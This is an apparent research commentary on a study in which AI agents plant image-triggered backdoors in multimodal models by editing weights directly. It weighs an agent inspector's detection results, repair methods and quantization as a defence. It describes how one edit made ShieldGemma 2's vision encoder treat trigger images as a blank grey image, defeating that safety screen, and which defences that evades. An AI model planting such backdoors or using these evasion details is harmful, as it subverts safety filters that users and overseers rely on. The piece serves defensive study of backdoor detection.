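*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI agents can plant effective image-triggered backdoors in open multimodal models by editing the models' weights directly, without training.

Another test used an agent as the inspector. The agent could read a model's weights but couldn't run the model, see any images or consult the original version. It had to label each model edited, unedited or undetermined. It flagged every backdoored model and labelled every clean one unedited.

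The experiments produced seven backdoored models from five originals, with about 0.9 to 4.3 billion weights each. The paper doesn't give the number of clean models. A detector that caught all seven backdoors could still miss up to 35% of such backdoors. If the clean models were just the five originals, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 45%. A company screening downloads would need a much tighter limit. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, even a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about five false alarms for each real case.

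The inspector found signs of a small manual edit: a few layers with unusually large weights next to smooth neighbours, signals passing through channels that were otherwise idle, and weights that pushed the output towards particular words, such as "Safe". Fine-tuning on poisoned data changes many weights slightly, so the inspector might find much less in the models that Wei, Yang and Liu's teams repaired. Dabholkar and colleagues didn't test it on backdoors planted by training, or on edits by an agent instructed to hide them. They mention that others use the same kind of editing to make models better at mathematics, so an inspector would also have to distinguish those edits from malicious ones.

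If the model is supposed to be an unchanged copy of a public release, the defender can download the original instead of repairing it. Repair matters when the attacker has edited a fine-tuned model whose other changes are worth keeping. OrthoPurify could then find the edit if it is among the strongest directions of the update, but a small edit might be hard to distinguish from the ordinary changes. PSR would probably restore an idle projector channel that carries the trigger's signal, because the clean loss would not keep that channel's score high. Clean fine-tuning would barely affect idle neurons, but fine-pruning's old assumption that backdoors use idle neurons fits these edits rather well.

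One backdoor avoids both PSR and RACER in principle. An agent altered the vision encoder of ShieldGemma 2, a model that screens images for unsafe content, so that a picture with the trigger produced the visual tokens of a blank grey image. The rest of the model was unedited and correctly judged a grey image to be safe. Restoring the projector would change nothing, and the language model's hidden states would look normal for a grey image. The repair would have to be in the encoder, where OrthoPurify or InverTune might work.

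Dabholkar and colleagues tried only one removal method, quantization, and it was unreliable. One backdoor in ShieldGemma 2 still worked every time at both four and eight bits, and one in PaliGemma worked 96% of the time at four bits. In most other cases, quantization broke both the backdoor and the model, even though the unedited originals still worked at the same precision. A model that breaks unexpectedly when quantized may therefore be worth checking for a backdoor, although a model without one can break too, as Qwen2-VL-7B did in Wei and colleagues' tests.
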